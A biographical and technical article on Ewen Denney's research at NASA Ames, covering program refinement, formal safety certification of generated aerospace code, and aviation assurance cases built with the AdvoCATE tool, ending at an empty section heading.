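# Ewen Denney: from formal methods to assurance research at NASA Ames

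## Training, early research and career at NASA Ames

Ewen Denney is a computer scientist who works on ways to show that software and the machines that depend on it are safe. Denney earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s and has worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California since at least September 2003. Denney's research began with mathematical proofs about programs and later moved to arguments about whole systems, mostly in aviation, and how to keep those arguments true once a system is in use. Denney described the purpose in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020): "our goal is to understand what is assurance." In this field, assurance is justified confidence that a system will do its job without causing unacceptable harm.

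### Specification, proof and assurance case

Formal methods use mathematical logic to specify software and to prove that it meets its specification. A specification states exactly what a program must do, but it can leave open how the program does it. A proof shows through logical steps that the program meets the specification on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

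*Product-oriented Software Certification Process for Software Synthesis* (Nelson, 2004), a NASA report to which Denney contributed, compares software certification with the certification of fire doors. Nelson describes how Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, specifies how to build a door, then takes a torch to a finished one and counts it as fireproof if it holds. He complained that software reviewers mostly looked at paperwork about the development process instead, while developers looked for bugs until the budget ran out. The report called for a similar certificate for software, based on a mathematical proof instead of a fire test.

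The comparison slightly overstates the strength of a fire test on a door, which covers only one door in one fire. A proof about a program is stronger because it covers every run, but only for the property that somebody wrote down.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its assurance goals in a stated environment. When the goal is safety, it is usually called a safety case. For a building with a fireproof door, the case would include the door's fire test, but also the spring that closes it, the inspections, and what the staff do in an alarm, because the door doesn't protect the building if people wedge it open. In *Automating the Assembly of Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney and Pai (2014) describe an argument that links safety claims to a body of evidence. Ganesh Pai is a safety researcher at Ames and has been Denney's main collaborator since 2011.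 Safety cases are older than their work. The 1990 report on the Piper Alpha disaster, on an oil platform in the North Sea, recommended them for offshore installations, and NASA lists defence, civil aviation, car making and nuclear regulation among the fields that use them now.

### The doctoral thesis

Denney's thesis, *A Theory of Program Refinement* (1998), is about how to turn a logical specification into a running program in small steps that each preserve correctness. Gordon Plotkin and John Power supervised it, and Don Sannella and Peter O'Hearn examined it. The title page is dated 1998, but some bibliographies give 1999, probably because Edinburgh's Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science issued the thesis as report ECS-LFCS-99-412.

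The central idea is to treat a specification as an unwritten piece of program, "some program x such that P", where P is a logical statement about x. Programmers already use a crude version of this when they write a stub, a dummy function body that lets them compile the program before writing the real function. Denney's example is a function that should sort a list of whole numbers but always returns the empty list. The program runs but gives wrong answers, and the programmer has to remember that the stub isn't real code.

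Denney replaces the dummy with a question mark and a type, `?int list`, meaning some unwritten code that produces a list of integers. A compiler can still check that the types fit, and can warn that work remains. This captures the "some x" half of the idea. Adding the "such that P" half gives a proper specification:

`Sort l = ?(l′ : int list) Sorted(l′) ∧ Permutation(l, l′)`

This describes a program that takes a list l and returns a sorted list l′ with exactly the same elements as l.

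Deriving a program from this specification starts with logic. If l is empty, then l′ is empty too. Otherwise l has a first element x and a remainder, and it is enough to sort the remainder and then insert x in the right place. Inserting x into a list m means splitting m into a front part with nothing greater than x and a back part with nothing smaller, then putting x between them. It is easy to prove that inserting x this way into a sorted list gives another sorted list, so the programmer can replace the original specification with this more detailed one without losing anything.

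The new specification describes the sorting of a list in terms of the sorting of a shorter list. A rule of the calculus moves that recursion out of the logic and into code:

`Sort l = listrec(nil, ?Insert, l)`

Here `nil` is the empty list, and `listrec` builds the answer from it by applying the insertion step once for each element of `l`. Only the insertion step is still unwritten. If a library has a function `ins` that provably inserts correctly, it can replace the stub, and the result, `listrec(nil, ins, l)`, is insertion sort. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it starts from the empty list, inserts 2, then 1, then 3, and ends with 1, 2, 3.

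Programmers do not have to verify the finished program, because they develop its proof along with it. Researchers call this "correct by construction". A step from r to r′ is correct if r′ satisfies every specification that r satisfies. Programmers can chain any number of correct steps, and they can refine one part of a large specification without changing the others.

Denney conceded that all this takes more work than just writing the program. According to the thesis, one benefit is a record of why the program looks as it does. Programmers make a series of decisions but keep only the code, so whoever verifies or maintains the program later must rediscover the reasons. An assurance case also records reasons, though for a whole system and mostly in ordinary language.

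Most of the thesis studies the two halves of "some x such that P" separately. Denney built one small calculus for stubs without logic and another for structured specifications without stubs. Both extend the simply-typed lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that theorists use in place of real programming languages. Denney's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 1998 paper on each half. The full calculus combines them, and a theorem shows that any refinement in it factors into purely logical reasoning and simple decomposition.

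For example, suppose the specification asks for a pair of numbers whose sum is even. A programmer might go directly to two stubs, each asking for an even number. Factoring splits this into two steps. The first, a logical step, strengthens "the sum is even" to "both numbers are even". The second, a decomposition, turns one stub for a pair into a pair of stubs. The decomposition is mechanical, so all the thinking is in the logical step.

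Denney also proved that adding stubs and specifications creates no new equations between ordinary programs, and that the calculus is sound, meaning that every refinement it can derive holds in the mathematical model. Completeness, meaning that every true refinement has a derivation, holds for the full calculus only in a restricted form that leaves out higher-order features.

### One program not yet chosen

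Denney's thesis is most argumentative about what a stub means. He takes it to stand for one program that nobody has chosen yet, and calls this underdeterminism. A nondeterministic program, by contrast, is finished but may give different results on different runs. For example, many functions satisfy the specification "a function that returns a number larger than its input". Once the programmer chooses to add one, the input 5 always gives 6. A nondeterministic program could give 6 on one run and 9 on the next.

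This changes which equations hold. Let f be an unwritten function from numbers to numbers, and consider the pair ⟨f(0), f(0)⟩. If f is a single function still to be chosen, the two components must be equal. If f is a nondeterministic function, each call can return a different number, so the pair could be ⟨6, 9⟩.

For the same reason, a stub cannot directly replace a variable. The function that turns n into ⟨n, n⟩ can only produce pairs of equal numbers, such as ⟨3, 3⟩, even if the number it is applied to has not been written yet. Copying the stub into both positions would give ⟨?, ?⟩, which also allows ⟨3, 8⟩. Denney therefore allows only finished code to replace a variable, and adds a "let" construct that postpones the replacement until the stub has become finished code.

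An ordinary variable cannot do the job of a stub, because the missing code often needs to refer to things that exist only at that point in the program. For example, the unwritten body of a sorting function has to refer to the list it sorts, which a value supplied from outside cannot do.

The best-known refinement calculus at the time, which Ralph Back, Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris had developed independently, used nondeterminism to express specifications. Denney wrote, "We believe this to be a mistake", arguing that nondeterminism concerns what programs do when they run, while a specification belongs to a level above the programming language, and that a developer may want both at once, for example in concurrent software. The argument seems right but incomplete. In the older approach, one has to decide whether an open choice works for or against the programmer when a program might never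 terminate. Denney thought this decision unnecessary, but the thesis leaves out such programs.

Denney's stated aim was to work out the theory fully in one small area, rather than to build an "industrial strength refinement calculus".

### Proof translation and smart cards, 2000 to 2002

The next papers applied proof to existing software. HOL and Coq are proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematical proofs for the computer to check. They use different logics, so a HOL proof must be translated before it can be used in Coq. *A Prototype Proof Translator from HOL to Coq* (Denney, 2000) described a tool that converts a recorded HOL proof into a simple low-level format, then translates that into Coq. The format works like the bytecode of a programming language, and the proof checker works like the virtual machine that runs it.

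Part of the attraction is independent checking. A proof assistant is a large program that may have bugs, whereas a simple format needs only a simple checker. Denney's prototype was an early attempt at the problem but did not settle it. Blanqui's *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq* lists it first among work on the problem, and later entries include work from 2007 and 2010 and a new tool from 2023.

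The other project concerned Java Card, a cut-down version of the Java language for smart cards. A card has very little memory, so a converter first turns ordinary Java class files into a compact format, the CAP file. This conversion might change how a program behaves. In 1999, the Lande project at IRISA, a computing laboratory in Rennes, France, issued a report by Denney on the conversion's correctness.

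In *Correctness of Java Card Method Lookup via Logical Relations*, Denney and Jensen (2000) then defined the conversion as a set of constraints between the two formats and proved it correct. Method lookup is the search for the code that a call refers to. They wrote one abstract description of how the bytecode runs and filled it in once for each format. To connect the two versions, they used a logical relation, which pairs data in one format with data in the other and requires operations on paired data to give paired results, so an observer cannot tell the versions apart. They automated the proof in Coq.

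A journal version appeared in 2002. For 2001, dblp lists a paper by Denney alone on the synthesis of a conversion algorithm and one with Marc Éluard and Thomas Jensen on the Java Card firewall.

### Employers and work at Ames

Denney and Jensen had proved one conversion correct for every program it might be applied to. At Ames, Denney worked on AutoBayes and AutoFilter, tools that write programs for statistical data analysis and state estimation, and this approach looked hopeless for them. Denney explained on a NASA homepage from about 2009, *Ewen Denney*, that such generators are extremely complex, so nobody should have to trust the generator in order to trust the code. Denney called the approach to avoid "the correct-by-construction paradigm", which had been the slogan of refinement in the thesis. The alternative was to check each generated program separately.

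Bernd Fischer, a computer scientist then at Ames, was Denney's most frequent co-author in these years. In *Formal Safety Certification of Aerospace Software* (2005), they wrote that engineers made little use of formal methods despite years of research, partly because the methods required so much labour and expert knowledge.

Denney's employers at Ames have been contractors. The earliest on record is QSS, which *Correctness of Source-Level Safety Policies*, written with Fischer, lists as Denney's affiliation in September 2003. Nelson's list of contributors from the same month also gives QSS as Denney's employer, as does *Adding Assurance to Automatically Generated Code*, written with Fischer and Johann Schumann, in March 2004. By 2005 Denney had moved to the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science of the Universities Space Research Association (USRA/RIACS). Fischer and Schumann had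 already been at RIACS in 2003, so the move put Denney in the same institute as close colleagues. Denney was still there in 2006, when Denney and Fischer argued in *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification* for generators that supply evidence about their own output.

By August 2011, Denney worked for SGT. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) lists SGT as the affiliation of all three. Denney and Pai published their first joint papers that year. Both were still at SGT in October 2017, when they presented their work at a company technology day in Houston (Denney and Pai, 2017, *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*). By September 2020, NASA listed both at KBR Wyle Services.

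Denney has changed employers more than research groups. The homepage of about 2009 lists Denney as a research scientist in Robust Software Engineering, and the 2020 article still places Denney there. According to NASA's *Robust Software Engineering*, the group aims to make the agency's mission software much more reliable and its software engineers more productive. The group must also produce technology that American industry can adopt, and Denney gave this in 2020 as a main motive for AdvoCATE, the group's software for building assurance cases.

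KBR's *Technical Fellows* page, which covers the firm's senior specialists, lists Denney as a Technical Fellow in "Safety and Mission Assurance; Formal Foundations" and credits the research with two patents. In 2024, Denney and Pai published a paper on safety measurement and dynamic assurance.

Denney has also helped organise conferences and edit their proceedings. With Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu, Denney edited the proceedings of the first NASA Formal Methods Symposium, held in April 2009 at Moffett Field, where Ames is based. In 2011 Denney was general chair of a conference on generative programming, which means writing programs that write programs. In 2013 Denney edited the proceedings of the Automated Software Engineering conference with Tevfik Bultan and Andreas Zeller, and ran a first workshop on assurance cases for software-intensive systems with Pai and three others.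 The conference directory page *Ewen Denney* also lists later programme committees, including Automated Software Engineering in 2021 and 2022 and NASA Formal Methods in 2023 and 2024.

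## Proving that generated code is safe

AutoBayes and AutoFilter turn a short description of a problem into a complete program. AutoBayes starts from a statistical model and generates code that fits the model to data. AutoFilter generates code that estimates a vehicle's position, attitude and speed from noisy sensor readings. Denney and colleagues give the example of a simple planetary rover, where the program must track the speeds of the left and right wheels and the direction of the chassis. One equation predicts the next values of these quantities from the current ones, and another relates them to the sensor readings. AutoFilter uses these equations to generate a Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeatedly predicts the vehicle's state and corrects the prediction using new measurements.

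Both tools build programs from schemas, code templates with conditions on when they apply. A 48-line specification of the attitude estimator for NASA's Deep Space One probe became 431 lines of code. Denney and Fischer's *Certifiable Program Generation* (2005) puts the combined size of the two generators at about 100,000 lines. A mistake in one schema can end up in every program that uses it. The aerospace software standard of the time, DO-178B, required developers to test a generator as strictly as the code it produced, which was slow and expensive.

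The alternative is to produce a separate safety proof for each generated program. This resembles proof-carrying code, introduced by George Necula in 1997, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. Michael Whalen, Schumann and Fischer published a first version of this approach for AutoBayes in 2002. Denney then helped extend it to more safety properties and to AutoFilter, and make it fully automatic.

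### From code to proof

A safety property is an exact statement of what a program must never do, such as reading outside an array. A safety policy is a set of proof rules designed to show that a program has the property. The rules use Hoare logic, which describes a command with a statement of the form "if P is true beforehand and the command finishes, then Q is true afterwards."

A tool called a verification condition generator applies these rules, working backwards from the end of the program. Suppose an array `a` has elements numbered 1 to 10, and the program runs `x := 2` and then `a[x] := 0`. The tool reaches the array access first and records that x must lie between 1 and 10. It then moves back to `x := 2` and replaces x with 2, which leaves the formula 1 ≤ 2 ≤ 10. Formulas like this are verification conditions, and if all of them are true, the program is safe in the stated sense.

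Some policies need information that the program doesn't store. To show that a program never reads a variable before giving it a value, the policy pairs each variable with a "shadow" variable that records whether the original has a value yet. The assignment `x := y` then produces the condition that y already has a value, and marks x as having one.

Loops are harder because the tool can't follow every pass separately. It needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. Finding invariants is usually what makes this kind of verification impractical. But the people who write a schema know what its loops are for, so they can put a template for the invariant next to the template for the code, and the generator fills in both together.

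A simplifier then breaks the conditions into smaller ones and removes the trivial ones. An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs without human help, tries to prove the rest. A separate program can check the finished proofs.

### An array that indexes another array

Denney and Fischer illustrate this with a simplified piece of AutoBayes output. It declares an array `a` with n elements and an array `b` with m elements, then runs two loops, each with i going from 1 to n:

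- Loop A stores a value f(i) in `a[i]`.
- Loop B stores a value g(i) in `b[a[i]]`, so it uses the numbers in `a` as positions in `b`.

If n is 3, m is 5 and loop A stores 2, 5 and 1, then loop B writes to `b[2]`, `b[5]` and `b[1]`, which all exist. If loop A stored a 6, loop B would write past the end of `b`.

The invariant at A is that every element filled so far lies between 1 and m, or formally, 1 ≤ a[j] ≤ m for every j from 1 to i − 1. Before the first pass no elements have been filled, so the invariant holds trivially. Each pass adds the value f(i), so the prover must show that f(i) lies between 1 and m. After the last pass the invariant covers the whole array, which gives the postcondition.

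The proof for loop B also needs this fact, so a separate step copies annotations forward through the code as far as they are guaranteed to stay true. The paper abbreviates the invariant at B to 1 ≤ a[i] ≤ m. To show that the invariant still holds after each pass, the proof needs the bound for every element of `a`, not only the current one. The postcondition of loop A provides that bound.

### Which parts need trust

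A wrong annotation can cause a false alarm, but it can't make unsafe code pass, because the tool has to prove the annotations too. Suppose a bug in the generator lets f(i) be 0. If the annotation is still 1 ≤ a[j] ≤ m, the proof fails at loop A. If the template has a matching mistake and gives 0 ≤ a[j] ≤ m, loop A passes, but the proof fails at loop B because `b` has no element 0. An invariant that is too strong fails because the code before the loop can't establish it, and one that is too weak doesn't help to prove the array access.

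This means that nobody has to trust the two largest components, the generator and the theorem prover. Denney and Fischer write that people still have to trust the safety policy, the verification condition generator, the proof checker, and the domain theory, which is the set of axioms about things like arithmetic and matrices. They kept the verification condition generator simple enough for a person to check by reading it. In their 2003 paper on safety policies, they had also developed a framework for proving a policy correct, so that a proof about the source code guarantees safety when the program runs.

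### The 2004 prover experiment

All this depends on whether theorem provers can handle the conditions without help. In 2004, Denney, Fischer and Schumann, in *Using Automated Theorem Provers to Certify Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*, tested this with five safety policies:

- Array bounds: every array access stays inside the array.
- Initialisation: every variable has a value before the program reads it.
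- Sensor input: the filter actually uses every sensor reading it receives.
- Symmetry: certain matrices in the Kalman filter stay symmetric.
- Norm: the entries of certain vectors add up to one, as probabilities must.

They generated four programs of 431 to 1,157 lines, including annotations. One estimated the attitude of Deep Space One, one was part of a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two analysed Hubble images of planetary nebulae. The Deep Space One program was a reconstruction, not the flight code. According to Denney and Fischer, in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*, the team generated a new filter from the mathematical model in the mission's requirements.

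Not every policy applied to every program, so there were 13 certification experiments. The team prepared the conditions in seven versions with different amounts of simplification, producing more than 25,000 proof tasks for each prover. Each task had a limit of 60 seconds. The team tested five provers: two versions of e-setheo, two of Vampire, and Spass. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three provers solved, first with almost no simplification and then with full simplification.

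| Policy | e-setheo (csp03F) | Spass | Vampire 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array bounds | 96.4 → 100 | 96.4 → 100 | 95.5 → 100 |
| Initialisation | 76.8 → 100 | 75.0 → 99.5 | 8.5 → 100 |
| Sensor input | 57.9 → 100 | 68.4 → 100 | 57.9 → 100 |
| Symmetry | 50.0 → 100 | 38.9 → 99.4 | 16.7 → 99.1 |
| Norm | 51.9 → 100 | 51.9 → 100 | 50.0 → 100 |

Only this version of e-setheo proved all 1,987 fully simplified tasks. It solved 280 of the 365 unsimplified ones. There are more simplified tasks because simplification splits large formulas. The last percentage point matters because a single unproved condition leaves a program without a certificate. Vampire proved 99.1% of the symmetry tasks, which left about a dozen unproved.

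Many of the hard tasks would be easy for a person. Changing the entries on the diagonal of a symmetric matrix can't make it asymmetric, because each diagonal entry is its own mirror image. But e-setheo could not prove this for a 2×2 matrix with two changes. Spass could, but it failed on a 3×3 matrix or with a third change, and the real programs had matrices of up to 6×6 with 36 changes. The team got around such problems by writing simplification rules for particular policies. The success therefore depended partly on people studying the failures and adding the missing mathematics by hand, and a new kind of program might need new rules.

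The table leaves out two conditions that were actually false. Both came from the sensor-input policy, because the Deep Space One and docking specifications declared initial state vectors but didn't use every element. Denney and Fischer attributed this to "a sloppy specification" in *Certifiable Program Generation* and to a conservative policy in their other 2005 paper.

The experiment also mostly skipped proof checking, because most provers didn't produce an explicit proof. In practice, people still had to trust the prover.

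Denney and colleagues also compared their system with PolySpace, a commercial tool that checks code for errors without running it. For the Deep Space One program, generating the code and proving that it satisfied three general policies took about two minutes in total, while PolySpace took about 22 minutes. The times aren't directly comparable because PolySpace checked a broader set of errors. It also raised many more false alarms.

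### What the proofs left out

A safe program can still compute the wrong result. For example, a filter that adds a correction it should subtract could pass all five policies and still give the spacecraft a bad estimate of its attitude. Denney and colleagues said their approach didn't remove the need for testing. The symmetry proofs also ignored rounding errors, and the proofs covered source code, so a faulty compiler could still introduce an error.

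The other problem was the work needed to write the annotation templates. For each new safety property, developers had to study the generated code, work out which annotations it needed, find the schemas that had produced each piece, and write a template for each one. The programs also needed many annotations. In the 2005 results, one 1,039-line image-analysis program needed 1,615 lines of annotations for the initialisation policy, after the tool had copied them everywhere they were required.

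The templates also went out of date. By 2006 the developers had changed AutoBayes without updating all its annotations, and the system could no longer prove some safe programs safe. Denney and Fischer called this "entropic decay" in *A Generic Annotation Inference Algorithm for the Safety Certification* (2006).

### Working out annotations afterwards

They solved this by leaving the generator unchanged and inferring the annotations from the finished code. This is very difficult for programs in general, but generated code is repetitive. AutoBayes and AutoFilter initialized matrices in only three ways, all of which a short library of patterns could describe: a list of separate assignments, a pair of nested loops, or nested loops that treat the diagonal differently.

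For the initialisation policy, the algorithm finds each place where the program reads a variable, then follows the possible paths back to where the variable gets its value. Suppose one loop fills a vector and a later loop adds up its elements. The algorithm recognises the first loop as a standard way of filling a vector, so it adds an invariant that the elements up to the current position have values, and a postcondition that all of them do. It then adds the same fact to the second loop, where the prover needs it. As before, if a pattern is wrong, a proof may fail, but unsafe code can't pass as a result.

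Denney and Fischer compared the two methods on four generated programs. Both methods certified the two AutoFilter programs. For two versions of an AutoBayes image-analysis program, the old templates left 6 and 10 conditions unproved. Inference left none unproved for one version and 5 for the other, because the library lacked a pattern. Inference was slower, but adding a pattern took much less work than changing the generator.

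The larger gain was that inference didn't need the generator's source code, which companies often keep private. Denney and Fischer turned this method into AutoCert, a tool that *NASA Tech Briefs* described in January 2011 as independent of the generator used. Someone still had to write the patterns, though. In *Generating Customized Verifiers for Automatically Generated Code*, Denney and Fischer (2008) admitted that customising the algorithm had been tedious and error-prone.

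### Explanations for engineers

Even a complete set of proofs is of little use to an engineer who has to approve the software, because the proofs consist of thousands of tiny logical steps with no obvious connection to the code. In his slides *The Future of Software Certification*, Denney distinguished verification, which shows that code is safe, from certification, which shows why it is safe.

An early attempt to explain why code is safe came from a summer project with Ram Prasad Venkatesan, a student at the University of Illinois. In *A Generic Software Safety Document Generator* (2004), Denney and Venkatesan described a tool that built its explanations from the verification conditions rather than the proofs, with labels that pointed back to lines of code. Suppose line 1 declares an array of ten elements, line 2 sets x to 0, and line 3 writes to `a[x]`. For array bounds, the tool explains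 that the access on line 3 is safe because line 2 sets x to 0, which is between 0 and 9. For initialisation, it only points out that line 2 gives x a value.

Denney also worked on the structure of proofs in general. *Hiproofs* (Denney, Power and Tourlas, 2006), first presented in 2005, defined a hierarchical proof as a tree whose nodes can contain other nodes, like boxes inside boxes. A proof by induction might appear as a single box labelled "Induction". That box contains the induction rule, a box for the base case and a box for the step case. The step box contains a rewriting step followed by the use of the induction hypothesis. A reader can stop at whatever level is detailed enough. Removing the boxes leaves an ordinary proof, so the hierarchy doesn't change what the proof establishes. According to a note in an earlier version of the paper, Denney had done most of this work in Edinburgh.

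In 2008, Denney and Fischer began to build safety cases around their proofs with Nurlida Basir of the University of Southampton, where Fischer then worked. *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code* (Basir, Denney and Fischer, 2009) describes the resulting safety cases as a "structured reading guide" to the proofs.

Basir, Denney and Fischer (2008) wrote in *Constructing a Safety Case for Automatically Generated Code* that "the proofs by themselves are no panacea", and they started from the ways a proof could be misleading. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, to show how unsafe code could get a certificate. The tool might overlook a dangerous place in the code. It might also prove the wrong condition or rely on an assumption that doesn't hold at that point, and a proof checker would catch neither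 mistake.

The safety case has three levels. The top level defines "safe" and notes that the proof covers only one property, applies to an intermediate form of the code, and doesn't show that the program ever finishes. The middle level covers every variable and every place where the program reads it. In the Deep Space One example, the program reads a matrix called `xhatmin` in three places. The bottom level contains the argument that, on every path to such a place, the variable has received a value and kept it, and links each claim to the verification conditions that support it.

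This makes some weak points easier to see. The argument assumes that the list of variables is complete, which a reviewer can check without knowing logic. It also depends on the simplifier being sound, although Denney and Fischer had left it off their list of trusted parts in 2005. Basir and colleagues filled in the examples by hand, however, and left the safety case for the certification tools themselves to future work. A later paper by Basir, Denney and Fischer, *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, extended the approach to the theorem provers' own proofs.

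## Assurance cases and the collaboration with Ganesh Pai

Around 2011, Denney's main subject changed from proofs about code to arguments about whole aircraft. The Swift, an unmanned aircraft under development at Ames, illustrates why. One hazard was that its nose might suddenly pitch down during landing, which could destroy the aircraft and damage the runway. To prevent this, the autopilot had to calculate the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. AutoCert, the verification tool from Denney's work with Fischer, could prove that the code followed the formula for this angle. But if the formula was wrong or the airspeed sensor gave bad readings, the verified code would still calculate the wrong angle.

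Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, present the part of the Swift's safety case that covers this problem. It makes three claims, each with its own evidence:

- The formula is valid: the aircraft's design team reviewed it.
- The sensor's calibration is accurate: the team has data from wind-tunnel experiments.
- The code follows the formula: AutoCert produced a proof.

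Other branches of the same argument use simulation results and a pre-flight checklist, so the proof is one of five items of evidence. Denney and Pai recommend choosing evidence to suit the claim. A proof works well for a claim that software computes the right function, but a claim about reliability may need long tests or simulations.

One of Denney and Pai's first joint papers is about measuring confidence in safety cases. Denney's dblp page lists Ibrahim Habli as its third author. Denney and Pai also had a practical reason to work on safety cases, because regulators often have no performance standards for new kinds of aircraft and ask operators to justify their flights instead. In 2017, Denney and Pai named two NASA projects that had to submit a safety case before they could fly.

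### An argument for Arctic flights

The first project was MIZOPEX, a 2013 mission to measure Arctic sea ice with small unmanned aircraft flown from Oliktok Point in Alaska. The aircraft had no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, and posting human observers along the route was too dangerous, so the team used an air-defence radar on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, required a safety case for this use of radar.

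In *Automated Assurance Cases*, a set of slides from about 2015, Denney and Pai describe how they looked for hazards. They combined five states of the radar system, eight phases of flight and three kinds of environmental conditions, and found about 26 cases that could lead to a mid-air collision. In one, the radar shows clear airspace, the aircraft sets out, and then the radar fails.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for arguments. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. Other elements state the context and the assumptions. Denney and Pai published a GSN argument for flights that use ground radar in this way. A small part of it, simplified, looks like this:

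- Goal: the system acceptably avoids other aircraft in the flight corridor.
  - Context: a definition of acceptable avoidance.
  - Assumption: the radar reliably detects and tracks other aircraft.
  - Strategy: consider procedures and equipment separately.
    - Goal: the procedures allow entry to the corridor only when the radar detects no other aircraft in the area it covers.
      - Evidence: the relevant item in the operating procedures.
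    - Goal: the aircraft helps others to avoid it by transmitting its altitude.
      - Evidence: the aircraft carries a suitable transponder.

No rule of logic guarantees that the smaller claims add up to the larger one, so this isn't a proof, but a reviewer can see where to ask questions. For example, the text of a procedure is evidence of what operators should do, but a reviewer might also want evidence that they do it. The top claim also depends heavily on the radar, and the full case includes a separate argument that the radar can detect other aircraft.

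### What a user builds in AdvoCATE

Denney, Pai and Josef Pohl introduced their software for this work in 2012. They explained in *AdvoCATE* that people could already draw safety arguments with several tools but had to do most of the work by hand. The first version was mainly a GSN editor that could also import AutoCert's proofs and convert files from other tools.

It has since grown into a set of linked records. Denney (2024), in *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, describes the main ones:

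- The hazard log lists what could go wrong and how serious it would be.
- The requirements log lists what the system must do to reduce those risks.
- The evidence log tracks tests, analyses and other data, including evidence that the team is still waiting for.
- The GSN argument explains why the evidence supports the safety claims.
- The safety architecture models how hazardous events lead to harm and which barriers reduce the risk.

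NASA's *AdvoCATE* page describes these as parts of one model, with links for tracing one item to another. If the Swift's engineers replaced the airspeed sensor, the old wind-tunnel data would no longer apply, and a user should be able to follow the links from that data to the calibration claim and then to the landing hazard.

Keeping the records consistent is harder than linking them. In 2018, Denney and Pai wrote that the number of relationships had grown as they added hazard tables and other records. They had started looking for a general way to carry changes from one record to another, because they didn't want to write special code for each pair.

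### Bow ties and barriers

The second project was a traffic management system for small unmanned aircraft, which NASA tested at Crows Landing, an airfield in California. The aircraft flew beyond their operators' sight, again with radar on the ground. The hazard table in Denney and Pai's 2017 slides covers an encounter with a general aviation aircraft, such as a private plane, and lists a collision as catastrophic and initially probable. The controls include detecting and avoiding the other aircraft, and deliberately ending the flight (flight termination). With the controls in place, the likelihood falls by two steps on the scale.

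A bow tie diagram shows how such controls fit into a chain of events. Threats are on the left, possible harm is on the right, and the moment when operators lose control of the hazard is the knot in the middle. A simple bow tie for this row could contain:

- Threat: a private plane enters the area.
- Prevention barrier: operators detect it by radar and steer the unmanned aircraft away.
- Top event, the knot: the two aircraft get too close.
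- Recovery barrier: operators terminate the flight.
- Consequence: a mid-air collision.

AdvoCATE can calculate risk from such a diagram. Barrier integrity is the probability that a barrier does its job when it is needed. For a path with two barriers of integrity I₁ and I₂, the calculation is:

`P(consequence) = P(threat) × (1 − I₁) × (1 − I₂)`

As an invented example, suppose a private plane enters the area on 1 flight in 100, radar avoidance works 99% of the time, and flight termination works 90% of the time. If a collision happens whenever both barriers fail, its probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 flights. When two threats lead to the same event, the tool adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both happen. It then combines the result with the worst-case severity to get a risk level.

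The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Operators might use the same radar screen to steer away and to decide when to terminate the flight, so they would lose both barriers if the screen failed. In the worst case, every failure of the first barrier also disables the second, and the probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000, ten times the calculated figure. Denney lists independence both as an assumption of the method and as something the written argument should justify, which is one reason to keep the argument and the calculation in the same tool.

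A safety architecture combines a system's bow ties in one model. Denney and Pai worked on this with Iain Whiteside and published two papers in 2017 and a longer one on aviation in 2019.

### Arguments from tables

Large arguments are hard to write and read. One slice of the Swift's safety case had more than 500 elements. Much of Denney and Pai's formal work is meant to make arguments of this size manageable.

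An argument pattern is an argument with blanks. In 2013, Denney and Pai published a formal definition of patterns, which lets a computer fill in the blanks from data. A simplified pattern for the Swift says that a hazard is mitigated if each of its causes is managed, and that a cause is managed if certain safety requirements hold. These rows come from the Swift's hazard table, slightly shortened:

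| Hazard | Cause | Mitigation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Bank A | Electrical overload | Wire sizing | Wires can carry the rated load plus a margin |
| Loss of Bank A | Mechanical decoupling | Fastener design | All fasteners have locking mechanisms |
| Loss of Bank A | Mechanical decoupling | Pre-flight checks | The checklist includes the fasteners |

AdvoCATE works through the table one row at a time. It uses the first row to build a complete branch from the hazard to the requirement about wires. The second row has the same hazard but a new cause, so the tool adds a branch below the hazard. The third row has the same hazard and cause, so the tool adds only a new mitigation and requirement below that cause. Another pattern starts with a requirement and continues to the tests or other checks that support it, so the tool can join the two patterns.

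Denney and Pai report that colleagues at Ames used this method on a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft. The resulting argument had well over 2,000 nodes and covered more than 500 requirements. If engineers change the table, the tool can regenerate the argument, which saves a lot of copying. But if they forget a hazard, the argument will omit it too.

### Hiding detail and finding gaps

Denney, Pai and Whiteside introduced hierarchical safety cases in 2013 and developed the theory further in 2015. In these cases, a reader can collapse part of the argument into a box that shows only a short description. In the radar argument, for example, several steps about what operators do to avoid other aircraft can become one box labelled "operator-directed avoidance".

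This is closely related to hiproofs, Denney's earlier nested proof trees. In both, opening all the boxes gives back the original flat structure. An engineer can also collapse a finished branch of a safety case, such as one that contains a formal proof, into a single item of evidence.

The steps inside a hiproof follow rules of logic, but a box in a safety case might hide a weak argument in ordinary English. Under Denney and Pai's definition, a box at least can't hide unfinished work, because the whole box counts as unfinished if any claim inside it still needs support.

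Denney also applied queries to proofs before safety cases, publishing a paper on querying proofs with David Aspinall and Christoph Lüth in 2012 and one on querying safety cases with Dwight Naylor and Pai in 2014. Users can label parts of an argument with details such as a hazard, a risk level or a regulation, then search by those details. When Denney and Pai searched the Swift's landing argument for claims about regulations, they found two branches, both without evidence. They also checked whether every claim in the argument eventually led to evidence, and the tool listed the claims that did not.

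These checks can find missing evidence but not unconvincing evidence. AdvoCATE has strict rules about how the parts of an argument connect, such as a ban on circular arguments, but almost none about what people write in those parts. A claim that the radar is reliable would pass the check for missing evidence even if the evidence were irrelevant, such as a photograph of the radar.

### Formal verification inside a safety case

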